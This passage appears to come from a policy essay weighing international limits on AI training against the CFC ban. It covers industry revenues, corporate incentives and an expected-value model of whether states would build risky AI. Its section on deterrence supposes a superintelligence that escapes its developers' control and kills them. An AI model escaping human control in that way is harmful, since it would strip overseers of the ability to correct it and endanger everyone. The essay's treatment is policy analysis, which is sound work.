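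Sales give a fairer comparison. Nvidia sold $130.5 billion of products in the year to January 2025, its last full financial year before Scher's talk. In 1986 the world used about 1.1 million tonnes of CFCs, which cost $1.5 billion to $2 billion at $1.30 to $1.75 a kilogram. That is roughly $4 billion to $6 billion in 2025 prices, less than Scher's $10 billion, which presumably includes some of the goods and services that relied on CFCs. Nvidia's sales were therefore 22 to 33 times those of the entire CFC industry. Scher's rough guess was one and a half orders of magnitude, or about 30 times, so his conclusion holds even though the figures he compared were mismatched.

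The $4 trillion still matters because much of it depends on future growth, which a limit on training would threaten. If customers could keep using existing models, a leading company might go on selling its current product for years without competing against a better one. Its shareholders could still lose a great deal, because they had paid for expected growth.

DuPont accepted limits on CFCs partly because it could sell the replacements. AI companies have no comparable product to switch to. Customers pay more for a more capable model, and Scher argues that greater capability also makes a model more dangerous. Specialised systems, such as those that predict protein shapes, could replace general models for some purposes, but they would not replace a system that can do most office work.

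AI companies share DuPont's wish not to be the only one held back. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind said at the World Economic Forum in 2026 that they favoured a slower pace but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Saying this required no sacrifice from the companies. A better test would be whether they supported a specific limit that affected their next model, as American CFC producers eventually supported limits on CFCs.

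### Would the danger deter the builder?

Scher argues that states could have a reason to limit AI even though it is profitable and useful in war. A superintelligence that its developers could not control might kill them along with everyone else. A government that understood this would gain nothing by building one, whereas a nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage over an enemy.

This reply is strongest when disaster is nearly certain. Suppose a government values success at 10 and a catastrophe at −100, and puts the chance of catastrophe at p. Building the system seems worthwhile if 10(1 − p) is greater than 100p, which is true when p is below about 9 per cent. A government that estimates the risk at 5 per cent would go ahead and one that estimates it at 20 per cent would not, so two governments that want the same things could still disagree about a treaty. A government that expects a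 rival to build the system anyway also has less reason to stop, since stopping would not remove the danger from the rival's project.

The reply also does not apply to AI that is useful in war and remains under control. An army can benefit from better drones or faster code-breaking without coming near superintelligence, and a low cap on training could limit some of these benefits. States have seldom given up weapons that offered a large advantage just because an accident was possible.

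Finke assumes that the members of an agreement would fear AI about as much as governments feared nuclear war in the 1960s. President Kennedy reportedly thought there was at least a one in three chance that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. Many leading AI researchers and executives signed a statement in 2023 that compared the risk from AI to that of nuclear war, but their signatures do not commit any government. In 1987 American officials could estimate how many skin cancer deaths cuts in CFCs would prevent. There is no widely accepted estimate like this for superintelligence, and people can reasonably disagree about how dangerous it would be and how soon it might arrive.

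Scholefield and colleagues suspect that governments and the public may act only after AI has caused concrete harm. They propose requiring companies to report incidents so that evidence accumulates. Reporting would probably help with fraud, hacking and other harms that grow gradually, but much less with an uncontrollable system if the first clear evidence of it were a catastrophe.
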